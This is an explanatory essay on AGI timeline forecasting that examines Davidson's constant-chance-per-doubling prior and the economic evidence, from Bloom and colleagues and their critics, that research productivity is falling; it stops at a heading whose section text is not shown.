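# Do diminishing returns to research tell us the chance of an AGI breakthrough?

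## What does it mean to give AGI a constant chance per doubling of research effort?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Forecasters usually predict the year it will arrive, but some start from the amount of research it will take. They add up all the work that has gone into AI so far, normally in researcher-years (one person working for one year), and ask how likely AGI is to appear as the total grows. This total is called cumulative research effort, or R.

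One answer is that AGI has the same chance of arriving each time research effort (R) doubles. The chance per doubling is the probability that AGI arrives during the next doubling, given that it has not arrived yet.

Part of the case for a constant chance per doubling comes from economics. In semiconductors, agriculture and medicine, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Transistor density and crop yields improve gradually, so economists can measure them every year and work out how much improvement a given amount of research produced. These forecasters treat AGI as a threshold event, which has either happened or not. Decades of crop data can show how fast yields rise with research, but not at what yield something altogether new would happen. The forecasting argument therefore has to apply a finding about gradual improvement to an event that happens once.

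### Doublings and fixed blocks of effort

Suppose that AI researchers have put in 100,000 researcher-years so far and that each doubling of the total has a 10% chance of producing AGI (both numbers are invented). The chance that *n* doublings all fail to produce AGI is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that it has arrived by then is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this with a rule that gives a 10% chance to every further block of 100,000 researcher-years.

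| Total researcher-years | Doublings | AGI by then, at 10% per doubling | Extra blocks | AGI by then, at 10% per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 800,000 | 3 | 27% | 7 | 52% |
| 3,200,000 | 5 | 41% | 31 | 96% |

Both rules give the same chance of AGI over the first doubling because it takes exactly one block. The third doubling takes four blocks and the fifth takes sixteen, so the chance under the block rule gets close to 100% while the chance under the doubling rule is still below 50%.

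A constant chance per doubling gives a constant chance per year only if total research effort grows at a constant rate. With a fixed staff of 10,000 researchers, the first doubling in this example takes ten years, the second twenty and the third forty, so the yearly chance of AGI keeps falling. If total effort instead grows by 11% a year, each doubling takes a little under seven years and the yearly chance stays level. Predicting a date therefore also requires a forecast of how fast the field will grow. The result also depends on the estimate of past effort, because starting from 50,000 researcher-years instead of 100,000 halves the new work needed for the next doubling.

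### Davidson's forecast

Tom Davidson made a detailed forecast of this sort in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to anticipate and influence the development of advanced AI. He focused on the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, partly because Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, had in 2016 put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years above 10%. Davidson defined AGI as a program, or a collection of programs, that can match any human at virtually any cognitive task and costs no more than the human would.

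He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people consider the start of AI as a field. Each year this person hears only how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and that AGI does not exist yet. He asked what probability of AGI by some future year would be reasonable for that person in 2021.

The person in isolation doesn't know what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving, how they compare with the brain, or what AI researchers expect, which is nearly everything that people usually argue about. Davidson left this evidence out because using it means taking a stand on hard questions, such as what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come. He wanted a starting point, such as 5%, that readers could then raise or lower based on the remaining evidence. He conceded that some people consider the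 missing evidence the most important.

Davidson counted attempts at AGI by dividing research into "trials", each with the same unknown chance of producing it, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial, and he tried several definitions. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) is an illustrated guide to the method.

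In the simplest version, each trial is a calendar year. Davidson gave the first year of AI research a 1 in 300 chance of success, and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. He arrived at these odds by comparing AGI with, among other things, ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and notable mathematical conjectures. The eleven successful technologies he listed took a median of 75 years to complete, and mathematicians settle notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He called all of these arguments fairly weak.

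The definition relevant to doublings counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial, so a doubling contains about seventy trials. Davidson set the chance per trial by assuming that this definition should give the same forecast as the calendar-year one if AI had grown like a typical research field. He took typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average for the US research workforce between 1930 and 2014. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by about 11.4% a year for two decades, so each year included more trials than it would have in a typical field. This raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to about 8%. The result depends a good deal on the choice of 4.3%. Using 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, gave a probability of 5.1%.

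On these central settings, Davidson's estimate of the chance that a doubling of research effort produces AGI starts at about 6% and falls as effort accumulates without success. If effort grows 11% a year, total effort doubles about 2.4 times between 2020 and 2036, so an 8% probability of AGI over those years works out at between 3% and 4% per doubling.

The last version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. The table gives his probabilities of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020.

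| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted mix of all three | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the central mix, Davidson put 30% weight on each definition and the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. This mix also gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. When he assumed that AGI had still not appeared by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. Even the lower figure does not account for what AI systems had learned to do in the meantime, so it differs from a forecast by someone who has followed the field.

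One of Davidson's side calculations shows how much the doubling rule relies on continued growth. He let the number of AI researchers grow by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then held it fixed. The probability that AGI would take more than 150 years of effort was 67%, compared with 51% for more than 10,000 years and 41% for more than 1.2 million years. Once the workforce stops growing, doublings become so rare that thousands of years of research add little to the total probability. He warned that these figures could be off by a few percentage points, but that would not change the pattern.

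### From falling productivity to a chance of AGI

Davidson counted research effort in percentages mainly because he did not know, even to within a factor of ten, how much research AGI would take, rather than because of diminishing returns. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, nearly all the probability would fall within a range of one or two factors of ten in total effort. A field growing exponentially would cross that range in about twenty years, and Davidson thought a forecast that narrow was far too confident. A constant chance per researcher-year would also, strangely, give the next year as good a chance of success as ever, even after a thousand years of failure by an ever larger workforce.

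He gave diminishing returns as a further reason in a footnote, citing measurements by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors. Later in the report he made this argument more precise, using the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research-driven growth. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. In Jones's model, this implies that each further 1% of progress takes more research than the 1% before it.

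The argument uses one more quantity, the technology level (A), an index of how far a field has advanced. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. In mature fields research productivity falls. The same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement in A as the field advances.
2. AI research behaves like those fields.
3. Equal percentage gains in A therefore need equal percentage gains in cumulative effort, so each doubling of R raises A by the same percentage.
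4. Each equal percentage gain in A has the same chance of reaching AGI.
5. Each doubling of R therefore has the same chance of producing AGI.

Steps 1 and 2 are both empirical claims. Economists can test Step 1 wherever they have a measure of output and a count of researchers, but Davidson could not test Step 2 because he had ruled out evidence about AI's own progress. He instead applied a pattern from the wider research economy to AI.

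Step 3 follows from Jones's model, but falling productivity alone does not guarantee it. Suppose the first 1% gain in A took a 5% increase in R, the next took 6% and the one after that 7%. Productivity would be falling, as step 1 requires, but each doubling of effort would produce less progress than the last. We again need data to tell whether real fields follow the model's curve closely enough.

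Step 4 is the assumption that turns a finding about gradual progress into a probability of AGI. Measurements of transistors or crops can show how A responds to research, but not where on the scale of A the breakthrough lies. Davidson said the equal-chance claim "is not a trivial claim", and he named an alternative, in which equal *absolute* increases in A have the same chance of bringing AGI. If an index of AI technology starts at 100, a 1% gain adds one point at first and ten points once the index has reached 1,000. If every point has the same chance of bringing AGI, the later 1% gain is about ten times as likely to do it, and the chance per doubling of effort rises as the field advances.

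Davidson preferred equal percentages for two reasons. He was uncertain by several factors of ten about how much A would have to increase to reach AGI, and his impression was that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent with each further 1% of progress. The second reason is a claim about the world, though he offered no count of breakthroughs to support it. The first reason describes his own uncertainty, and it could support the conclusion without any economics, because someone who has no idea how many researcher-years AGI will take might spread belief evenly over doublings of R and skip steps 1 to 4. To the extent that Davidson's forecast rests on this kind of ignorance, it depends less on the evidence of diminishing returns than the numbered argument suggests.

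The assumption is also easy to miss. In the published report, it is a bullet point in the sixth section, where Davidson explains his choice of trial. Robin Hanson, an academic who reviewed the report, began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the front with papers whose readers have to dig for them.

Davidson himself called the constant chance per trial unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in the first year of the field, and he returned to the objection in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser's review. To see how much it mattered, he simulated models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, the chance of AGI starts very low and climbs. After about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the chance in the simple model, provided that both models give the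 same probability of success in the first hundred years.

This is reassuring only to a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps are left. In the step-by-step models just one might remain, and that possibility keeps the probability up. Davidson also calculated what happens when the forecaster knows that several independent pieces of AGI are still missing after 64 years of attempts. He gave each piece generous odds, a 50% chance of success in the first year. The probability of AGI by 2036 was 20% with one piece missing, 4% with two, and 0.8% with three. He left such knowledge out of his main forecast because including it would have required contested judgments about the state of AI. But a forecaster who has such knowledge and trusts it has no reason to keep the chance per doubling constant.

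A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, rejected the idea of a clear-cut "first trial" whose probability bears on all the later ones. The same commenter mentioned, as a quibble, that an outcome might have "some degree of AGI-ness" instead of simply being AGI or not. This is more than a quibble for step 4, because if AGI comes by degrees, a forecaster has to choose a threshold before a chance per doubling means anything, and a different threshold could give a different chance.

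## What shows that ideas are getting harder to find?

Davidson's argument starts from the claim that research productivity falls in mature fields. The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with technological progress in computer chips, farming, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. In almost every case, effort rose steeply while progress stayed level or slowed.

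"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests a prediction from growth theory. In a 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, a fixed number of researchers keeps the economy growing at a steady percentage forever, because existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to produce. The model predicts that doubling the number of researchers will double the growth rate, but growth did not respond this way in the twentieth century.

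Romer's model could still be consistent with a rising number of researchers. Economies develop more kinds of product over time, and if each kind has its own research team, the total number of researchers can rise without any team becoming less productive. National statistics cannot rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at narrow cases such as corn seed and computer chips, where more and more people were working on the same thing.

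### Measuring research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate of a field's output divided by its effective number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 5,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen by a factor of five.

Few industries have counted their researchers consistently for decades, but many have records of what they spent on research and development (R&D). Bloom and colleagues divided each year's spending by the average earnings of US college graduates that year and called the result the effective number of researchers. In an invented example, a seed company spends $10 million in a year when graduates earn $50,000, and later spends $200 million in a year when they earn $100,000. Its spending rises 20-fold, but its effective number of researchers rises only tenfold, from 200 to 2,000.

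Dividing research spending by wages instead of consumer prices keeps a general pay rise for graduates from counting as extra research. The method treats spending on laboratories and equipment as if it had paid for more researchers, and it counts a scientist on twice the average salary as two people.

To compare fields, they used a version of Charles Jones's growth model:

growth rate of A = α × S ÷ A^β

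Here A is the technology level, S is the effective number of researchers at the time, and α is a constant. The diminishing-returns exponent (β) is the percentage by which research productivity falls when A rises by 1%. If β is zero, productivity never falls and the model is the same as Romer's. Bloom and colleagues estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in A.

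Adding up the equation over time shows that A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research effort (R) once R is large compared with its starting value. A 1% gain in A then takes about β% more cumulative research.

### Computer chips

According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues used this doubling as their measure of output, which means steady growth of about 35% a year with continuous compounding.

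Measuring the effort was harder, because many chip makers also make other things. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) describes collecting R&D spending for more than 35 multinational companies and using patents to estimate the share spent on semiconductors. If 20% of a conglomerate's patents were in the semiconductor class, 20% of its R&D was counted. Other versions of the measure counted all the R&D of specialists such as Intel, or included the makers of chip-manufacturing equipment.

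| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Yearly growth in transistors per chip | 35% | 35% |
| Growth divided by researchers | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.8% a year, so it halved about every ten years. Dividing that 6.8% by the 35% annual growth in transistors per chip gives a β of about 0.2, which means research productivity fell about 0.2% for each 1% increase in transistors per chip.

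This β is low for such a large fall in research productivity because transistor counts doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, which multiplied them by about three million. Research effort rose 18-fold over those doublings, so each one took on average only about 14% more researchers than the one before.

### Crops, medicine, firms and the US economy

The next table gives the main estimates for the other fields, with chips for comparison. The crop figures cover research on improving seeds, and the disease figures are based on the number of scientific publications instead of spending. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. Economists often use it as a stand-in for technology.

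| Field and measure of output | Period | Rise in research effort | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn: yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 9.9% | 7.2 |
| Soybeans: yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7.3% | 6.3 |
| Cotton: yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.4% | 2.5 |
| Wheat: yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 6.1% | 6.8 |
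| Drugs: new approvals | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 3.5% | – |
| All cancers: years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 0.6% | – |
| Breast cancer: years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 6-fold | 6.8% | – |
| Heart disease: years of life saved | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 3.9% | – |
| Stock-market firms: sales | Three decades | Varies by firm | 11.1% | 1.1 |
| US economy: TFP | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 5.1% | 3.1 |

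Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while seed research grew much faster. The estimated fall in research productivity depends on what counts as crop research. When Bloom and colleagues included work on protecting crops from pests and disease, β for corn dropped from 7.2 to 4.5. For cotton, research productivity went from falling to rising by 1.3% a year, the one clear exception among their crop results.

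For drugs, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts the new molecular entities, compounds that are not versions of an existing medicine, that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. The yearly number showed little trend for decades while research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then recovered somewhat as approvals increased, reaching about a fifth of its 1970 level in 2014.

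Drug approvals are a crude measure, as Bloom and colleagues admit, because a count gives minor and major drugs the same weight, and only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes. They put more trust in their figures for single diseases, which estimate how many years of life people gained as fewer of them died.

In the mid-1980s, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. This decline is much steeper than the 0.6% a year in the table, which counts all cancer publications, because the number of trials rose 14-fold while publications rose 3.5-fold. Before the decline, from 1975 to the mid-1980s, cancer research had become more productive. ZME Science reported that the research team suggested ideas in some areas may get easier to find at first and harder later.

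Deaths can also fall for reasons other than research. For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues used the death rate among everyone aged 55 to 64, so lives saved by people quitting smoking count as a result of heart research. For cancer, they used patients' survival after diagnosis, which avoids part of this problem.

The results for firms are less direct evidence about technology. Bloom and colleagues measured the research output of publicly listed companies by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Research productivity fell by between 4.5% and 14.5% a year across the four measures, but a company can also lose sales because a competitor has a better product or cheaper labour.

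For the economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold and TFP growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41.

### Why β differs so much

Research productivity fell by 6.1% a year for wheat and 6.8% a year for chips, yet β is 6.8 for wheat and 0.2 for chips. Nearly all the difference comes from the growth of output, since wheat yields grew by about 0.9% a year and transistor counts by 35%.

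β therefore depends on the scale on which people record progress. Suppose that engineers described chips by the width of a transistor instead of the number that fit on a chip. Halving the width fits four times as many transistors into the same area, so 35% growth in the number is only 17.5% growth in fineness. β would double, from 0.2 to 0.4, although the chips and the research behind them were exactly the same.

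Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the chip industry show how much the choice of measure matters. When they used TFP growth in semiconductor manufacturing instead of transistor counts, they got a β of 0.4, even though both estimates cover the same industry over roughly the same decades.

The high β for corn and the low one for chips thus reflect how much research accompanied each percentage point of improvement on two very different scales, and do not show that plant breeders face harder problems than chip designers. A forecaster who wants a β for another technology has to choose a scale for it first, and a β borrowed from chips or crops is tied to the scale used to measure them.

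### What makes research less productive

The most familiar explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Once chip designers have made the simple improvements, only the difficult ones are left. Economists have built models in which researchers search among ideas of varying quality and find it harder and harder to beat the best one so far.

The economist Benjamin Jones gave another explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). New researchers must learn what earlier ones discovered before they can add to it, and the amount to learn keeps growing. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but narrow specialists need bigger teams. Jones found in patent records that inventors had become older when they first patented something, more specialised, and more likely to work with others. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues point out in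 *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026) that Jones used a model to connect these trends to economic growth and did not test the connection with data on output.

Whether research productivity could rise again depends partly on why it fell. If the easy ideas are gone, better training will not bring them back. But if researchers now take longer to reach the frontier, better teaching or tools that make existing knowledge easier to use could help. We cannot use Bloom and colleagues' figures to tell these causes apart, because as a field advances, it has fewer easy ideas left and newcomers have more to learn.

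Crowding could also be part of the explanation. When many teams chase the same idea, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, however many good ideas remain. Growth economists call this "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues cite work by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu, who suggest that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends.

The β estimates in the table are calculated as if the advance of technology caused the whole fall in productivity. If crowding caused some of it, the true β is lower. Progress would then depend on how fast people did the research as well as on how much they did in total, so 10,000 researchers working for ten years would achieve less than 1,000 working for a hundred. A forecast based only on cumulative effort would predict the same progress from both groups.

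### Percentages or absolute steps

Anyone measuring research productivity also faces Davidson's choice between percentage and absolute gains. Bloom and colleagues count every 1% improvement as the same amount of progress. A note on an early version of their paper, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series, agreed that ideas were getting harder to find on this measure, then asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?"

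Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) develops this objection. Philippon found that TFP grows in a straight line, by a constant amount each year, whereas most growth models assume that it grows exponentially, by a constant percentage. An index that starts at 100 and gains two points a year grows by 2% in the first year and by 1% once it reaches 200, without any loss of inventiveness. According to NYU Stern's summary of the work, the straight line fitted better than the exponential in every country with TFP data. Philippon also found that the size of the yearly gain changed occasionally, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930.

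In a newer paper, *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared the two patterns statistically. The comparison favored the straight line for the United States, even when they began by giving it a low probability. Professional forecasts and TFP figures from other countries also fitted the straight line better.

If this is right, a falling *growth rate* is not a sign that research is failing. But research productivity could still have fallen, because the number of researchers has grown. If the US economy gained the same amount of TFP each year while research effort rose 23-fold, the gain per researcher fell by a factor of 23.

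In the model, β determines whether the choice of measure changes the answer. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A shows that the absolute gain per researcher is α × A^(1−β), which shrinks as technology advances if β is above 1 and grows if β is below 1. Corn, wheat, soybeans and the US economy all have a β well above 1, so their research productivity fell on either measure.

Chip research, by contrast, has become far more productive if progress is measured in absolute steps. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors added to a chip with each doubling grew about three-million-fold, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. The number added per researcher therefore grew more than 100,000-fold.

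The objection does not apply to the medical results. Bloom and colleagues measured the output of drug research by the number of drugs approved and the output of disease research by years of life saved, and research productivity still fell.

The economist Matt Clancy reviewed this heated debate for the OECD in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*. He found considerable agreement that the data show technology does not keep improving by a constant percentage when the supply of research is constant. Philippon's straight lines are compatible with that finding, but he disputes treating a constant percentage as normal.

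### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

Research employs a larger share of the workforce than it used to. If the people best suited to research joined first, those who joined as the field grew would be less suited to it on average, and productivity per researcher would fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a fall in the average ability of researchers explains a substantial part of the trend. They built a model in which workers choose between research and other jobs based on what they could earn in each, fitted it to earnings data, and concluded that average ability has fallen considerably. They describe the effect as transitional, because the share of people working in research cannot rise forever, and once it levels off, average ability should stop falling.

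Ekerdt and Wu add more direct evidence in the July 2026 appendix to their paper. They compared two US surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, that followed young people into working life and recorded their scores on a military aptitude test. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more widely spread scores than those in the earlier one. People in other occupations showed no such change.

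Patent records support the same conclusion. Ekerdt and Wu grouped inventors by the decade of their first patent and compared how often later patents cited their early work. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later group may have had less experience. The growing burden of knowledge may also have slowed that group, in which case the gap is a symptom of ideas getting harder to find rather than an alternative explanation.

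Bloom and colleagues had anticipated a version of this problem. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented. Graduate wages would then rise more slowly than the wage of a researcher of fixed quality, and dividing by them would exaggerate the growth in research effort. When Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with wages growing one percentage point a year faster, β fell from 3.1 to 2.5 for the US economy and from 7.2 to 6.4 for corn, and stayed at about 0.2 for chips.

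The size of the fall is the main difficulty with explaining it by ability alone. The average chip researcher of 2014 would have to be one-eighteenth as effective as the average one of 1971, while a 43% drop in citations is less than a twofold difference. Citations are a rough guide to ability, so the true decline could be larger, but it would have to be much larger. Falling ability could more plausibly account for a good part of the slower declines in research productivity, such as the one in cotton.

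Even a partial effect matters for a forecast that counts researcher-years. If recent researcher-years are worth less than early ones, effort has grown more slowly than the head count and doubled fewer times.

### Do firms still produce ideas?

In their data on firms and the US economy, Bloom and colleagues observed research effort and growth, but not ideas themselves. They inferred from these measures that ideas had become harder to find. Fort and colleagues argue that the problem could instead lie in turning ideas into growth.

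Researchers linked US patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the familiar pattern. R&D tripled, but growth in sales per worker did not rise. They then separately measured how much R&D it takes to get a patent and how much growth follows from one.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. They fell only among publicly listed firms, which many earlier researchers had studied and which account for a shrinking share of patents. Individual firms also got more out of extra spending. A firm that raised its R&D by 10% tended to get 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the 2010s. Fort and colleagues found broadly similar results when they used citations or counted only "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

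Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was at least as strong at the end of the period as at the beginning. But the growth that patents did not account for declined, especially after 2002. Changes in regulation or competition might be responsible, or firms might be benefiting less from one another's ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests a related possibility, that ideas have become harder to sell.

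In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reached a similar conclusion about US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. A given increase in R&D raised a firm's productivity by more at the end of the period than at the start. They infer that R&D now goes out of date faster as rivals overtake it. Firms would then have to keep spending just to hold their position, and total growth could stay flat even though the research worked.

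These findings weaken the evidence from firms and from the whole economy, but they conflict less with the β estimates than the titles suggest. Fort and colleagues measure patents per dollar, which is an absolute quantity, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. Suppose A is the number of patents so far and every researcher produces one a year. A thousand researchers then increase a stock of 10,000 patents by 10% a year, but a stock of 100,000 by only 1%. Research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense has fallen tenfold, even though each researcher produces as many patents as before. In the model, this is a β of exactly 1. Rising patents per dollar would point to a β below 1, which can still be well above zero.

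Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas because companies keep many inventions secret. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could be the ones that matter most for growth and could be getting harder to find. They think the steady link between patents and growth makes this less likely.

They also object that Bloom and colleagues estimate a different β for each field and period, although the equation contains only one. This lets the model fit any history of effort and growth, so a good fit is no evidence that the model is right. Testing it would mean estimating β from one period of a field's history and checking whether that value predicts the next. Productivity in cancer research rose and later fell, which suggests that the model would fail this test in some fields.

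These criticisms apply less to the evidence on chips and crops than to the evidence on sales or TFP. Weak competition or heavy regulation might explain why a firm with good ideas fails to grow, but they do not so easily explain why doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it used to.

### Problems with the data and the choice of cases

The writer Alexey Guzey has argued that nobody should use TFP to measure innovation. Economists calculate TFP as the part of output that labour and capital don't account for, so it also reflects recessions, changes in regulation and errors in the output, labour and capital figures. It can fall for years even when a country has lost no technical knowledge. This is a serious problem for the US economy's β of 3.1, which is based entirely on TFP, but it doesn't affect the transistor counts.

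The blog Nintil questioned the data on chips and the selection of firms. The early records are the weak point, because if Bloom and colleagues missed a large share of the semiconductor research companies did in the early 1970s, they overstated the growth in effort since then. But they would have to have missed about seventeen-eighteenths of that early research for the measured decline in research productivity to disappear.

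In farming, it is unclear whose research to count, because American farmers benefit from plant breeding in other countries and US companies sell seed abroad. For agriculture as a whole, Bloom and colleagues got a β of 2.2 with US research and 3.3 with research worldwide, although the two estimates also cover different periods. Weather, pests and the amount of fertiliser also affect yields. Some research only keeps yields from falling as pests adapt, and a measure based on growth leaves out that benefit.

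Nintil mentions a follow-up in which Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund used the same method on firms in Germany and China and found that research productivity was falling there, as it was in the United States.

These disputes leave the size of β much less certain than its sign. For corn, β ranges from 4.5 to 7.2 depending on which research is counted, and for chips, choosing a different output doubles it. It is harder to find reasonable choices under which constant research effort would have kept chips or corn yields improving at a constant percentage rate.

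### What the figures record

To calculate research productivity over forty years, economists need a measure of output that means the same thing at the beginning and the end. Chips and crops have such measures, because people were already counting transistors and weighing harvests in the 1970s and still wanted more of both in the 2010s. Moore's law is famous because progress was so regular, which makes it a convenient but unusual case to study.

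The requirement excludes fields where researchers worked for decades towards a single result. Such fields may have nothing to measure before they succeed, and afterwards they have one event and no growth rate. It also excludes fields that people gave up on, and technologies that replaced an old product with something measured in different units.

Within the fields they studied, Bloom and colleagues deliberately removed much of the unevenness in growth. They smoothed crop yields with a statistical filter and then averaged growth over five years, because a drought can lower yields however good the research is. For transistors, they assumed a constant growth rate. These are sensible ways to estimate an average, but they also smooth out any sudden advance.

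American farmers began planting genetically engineered corn commercially in 1996, during the period the corn figures cover. Any effect it had on yields is included in the average growth rate of about 1.4% a year. Nobody could tell from that series when engineered corn arrived or how much research it took to develop.

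## How do diminishing returns become a chance per doubling?

To turn diminishing returns into a chance of AGI, a forecaster needs a probability distribution over the difficulty threshold (T), the technology level at which AGI arrives, because nobody knows T in advance. One particular distribution gives the same chance of AGI in every doubling of cumulative research effort (R).

### From research effort to technology

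In Bloom and colleagues' growth model, the technology level (A) grows at the rate α × S ÷ A^β, where α is a constant, S is the number of researchers and β is the diminishing-returns exponent. Multiplying the growth rate by A^β and adding up over time shows that every researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β, however advanced the field is.

If that line starts from zero, A^β is proportional to R. Setting both A and R to 1 at the start of the forecast then gives:

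A = R^(1/β)

When β is 3, roughly the estimate for the US economy, the technology level A is the cube root of total research effort R. It takes 8 times as much research to double A and 1,000 times as much to raise it tenfold. Each doubling of R raises A by 26%, no matter how much research came before it.

Davidson derived the same relationship for AI. He assumed that the field was growing steadily by 1956 and that people had done a little relevant research before then. Without that earlier research, the first researcher-year would have been an infinite percentage increase in R.

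### Adding a belief about the threshold

Suppose the forecaster's belief about T follows a power law:

P(T is above x) = x^(−k)

Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution. The higher k is, the sooner the forecaster expects to reach the threshold as technology improves. With k = 0.5, there is a 50% chance that AGI needs more than 4 times the starting technology level, and a 10% chance that it needs more than 100 times.

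With this belief, the next doubling of A always has the same chance of reaching T. For k = 0.5, that chance is 29%, whether technology has improved twofold or a thousandfold. This is a mathematical version of step 4 of Davidson's argument, the claim that equal percentage gains in technology have equal chances of producing AGI.

AGI has not arrived by the time effort reaches R if T is above R^(1/β). Putting that level into the power law gives:

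P(no AGI by R) = R^(−k/β)

Each doubling of R multiplies this probability by 2^(−k/β), so:

chance per doubling = 1 − 2^(−k/β)

The chance per doubling does not depend on the total amount of past research. With β = 3 and an invented value of k = 0.5, the chance is about 11% in every doubling.

| Total effort (R) | Technology level (A) | Chance that AGI has not arrived | Chance during the latest doubling |
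|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 1.26 | 89% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 79% | 11% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 71% | 11% |
| 64 | 4.00 | 50% | 11% |

The chance per doubling is constant only if the field's own research accounts for its starting technology level. Suppose nine-tenths of the starting value of A^β came from other fields, such as mathematics and electronics. The first doubling of the field's own research would then raise A^β by only 10%. With the same k and β, the chance of AGI would be 1.6% in the first doubling and would rise to nearly 11% by the tenth, as the knowledge from other fields became a small part of the total. A young field whose starting knowledge came mostly from other fields might therefore not follow the doubling rule for some time.

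### Why productivity data cannot supply the number

The chance per doubling depends on k divided by β. Economists estimate β from records of research and output, but those records contain no information about k, which describes where AGI lies on the technology scale, so the same history of falling productivity is compatible with very different forecasts. All the rows below use a β of 3.

| k | Chance that AGI needs more than 10 times the starting technology level | Chance per doubling of effort |
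|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 11% |
| 1 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% |

We can't make the forecast from β without k, because both depend on the scale used to measure technology. Suppose researchers report the square of A instead of A. Each doubling of effort then raises the index by 59% instead of 26%, so β halves from 3 to 1.5. The threshold also changes, from T to T². The chance that T² is above x is the chance that T is above the square root of x, so k halves too, from 0.5 to 0.25. The ratio of k to β is still one-sixth and the chance per doubling is still 11%, as they must be, because relabelling the index cannot change when AGI arrives.

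Keeping k at 0.5 on every scale would give absurd results. The β of 0.2 for transistor counts would give an 82% chance per doubling, and the β of 7.2 for corn yields would give less than 5%. Most of that gap comes from the units used to measure transistors and corn.

β does become informative once someone has a reasoned belief about T on a particular scale. Imagine a good index of AI technology, and a forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that AGI needs a fourfold improvement on it, which corresponds to a k of 0.5. If new data raised the estimate of β on that index from 3 to 6, the chance per doubling would fall from 11% to under 6%. But this forecaster has already made a judgment about how far AI is from AGI, which is the kind of judgment that Davidson set out to avoid.

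Davidson did not need a value for β, because his derivation works for any β above zero. The productivity data helped him choose what to count as a trial, but he based the chance that a trial succeeds on the record of other research projects.

### If research productivity did not fall

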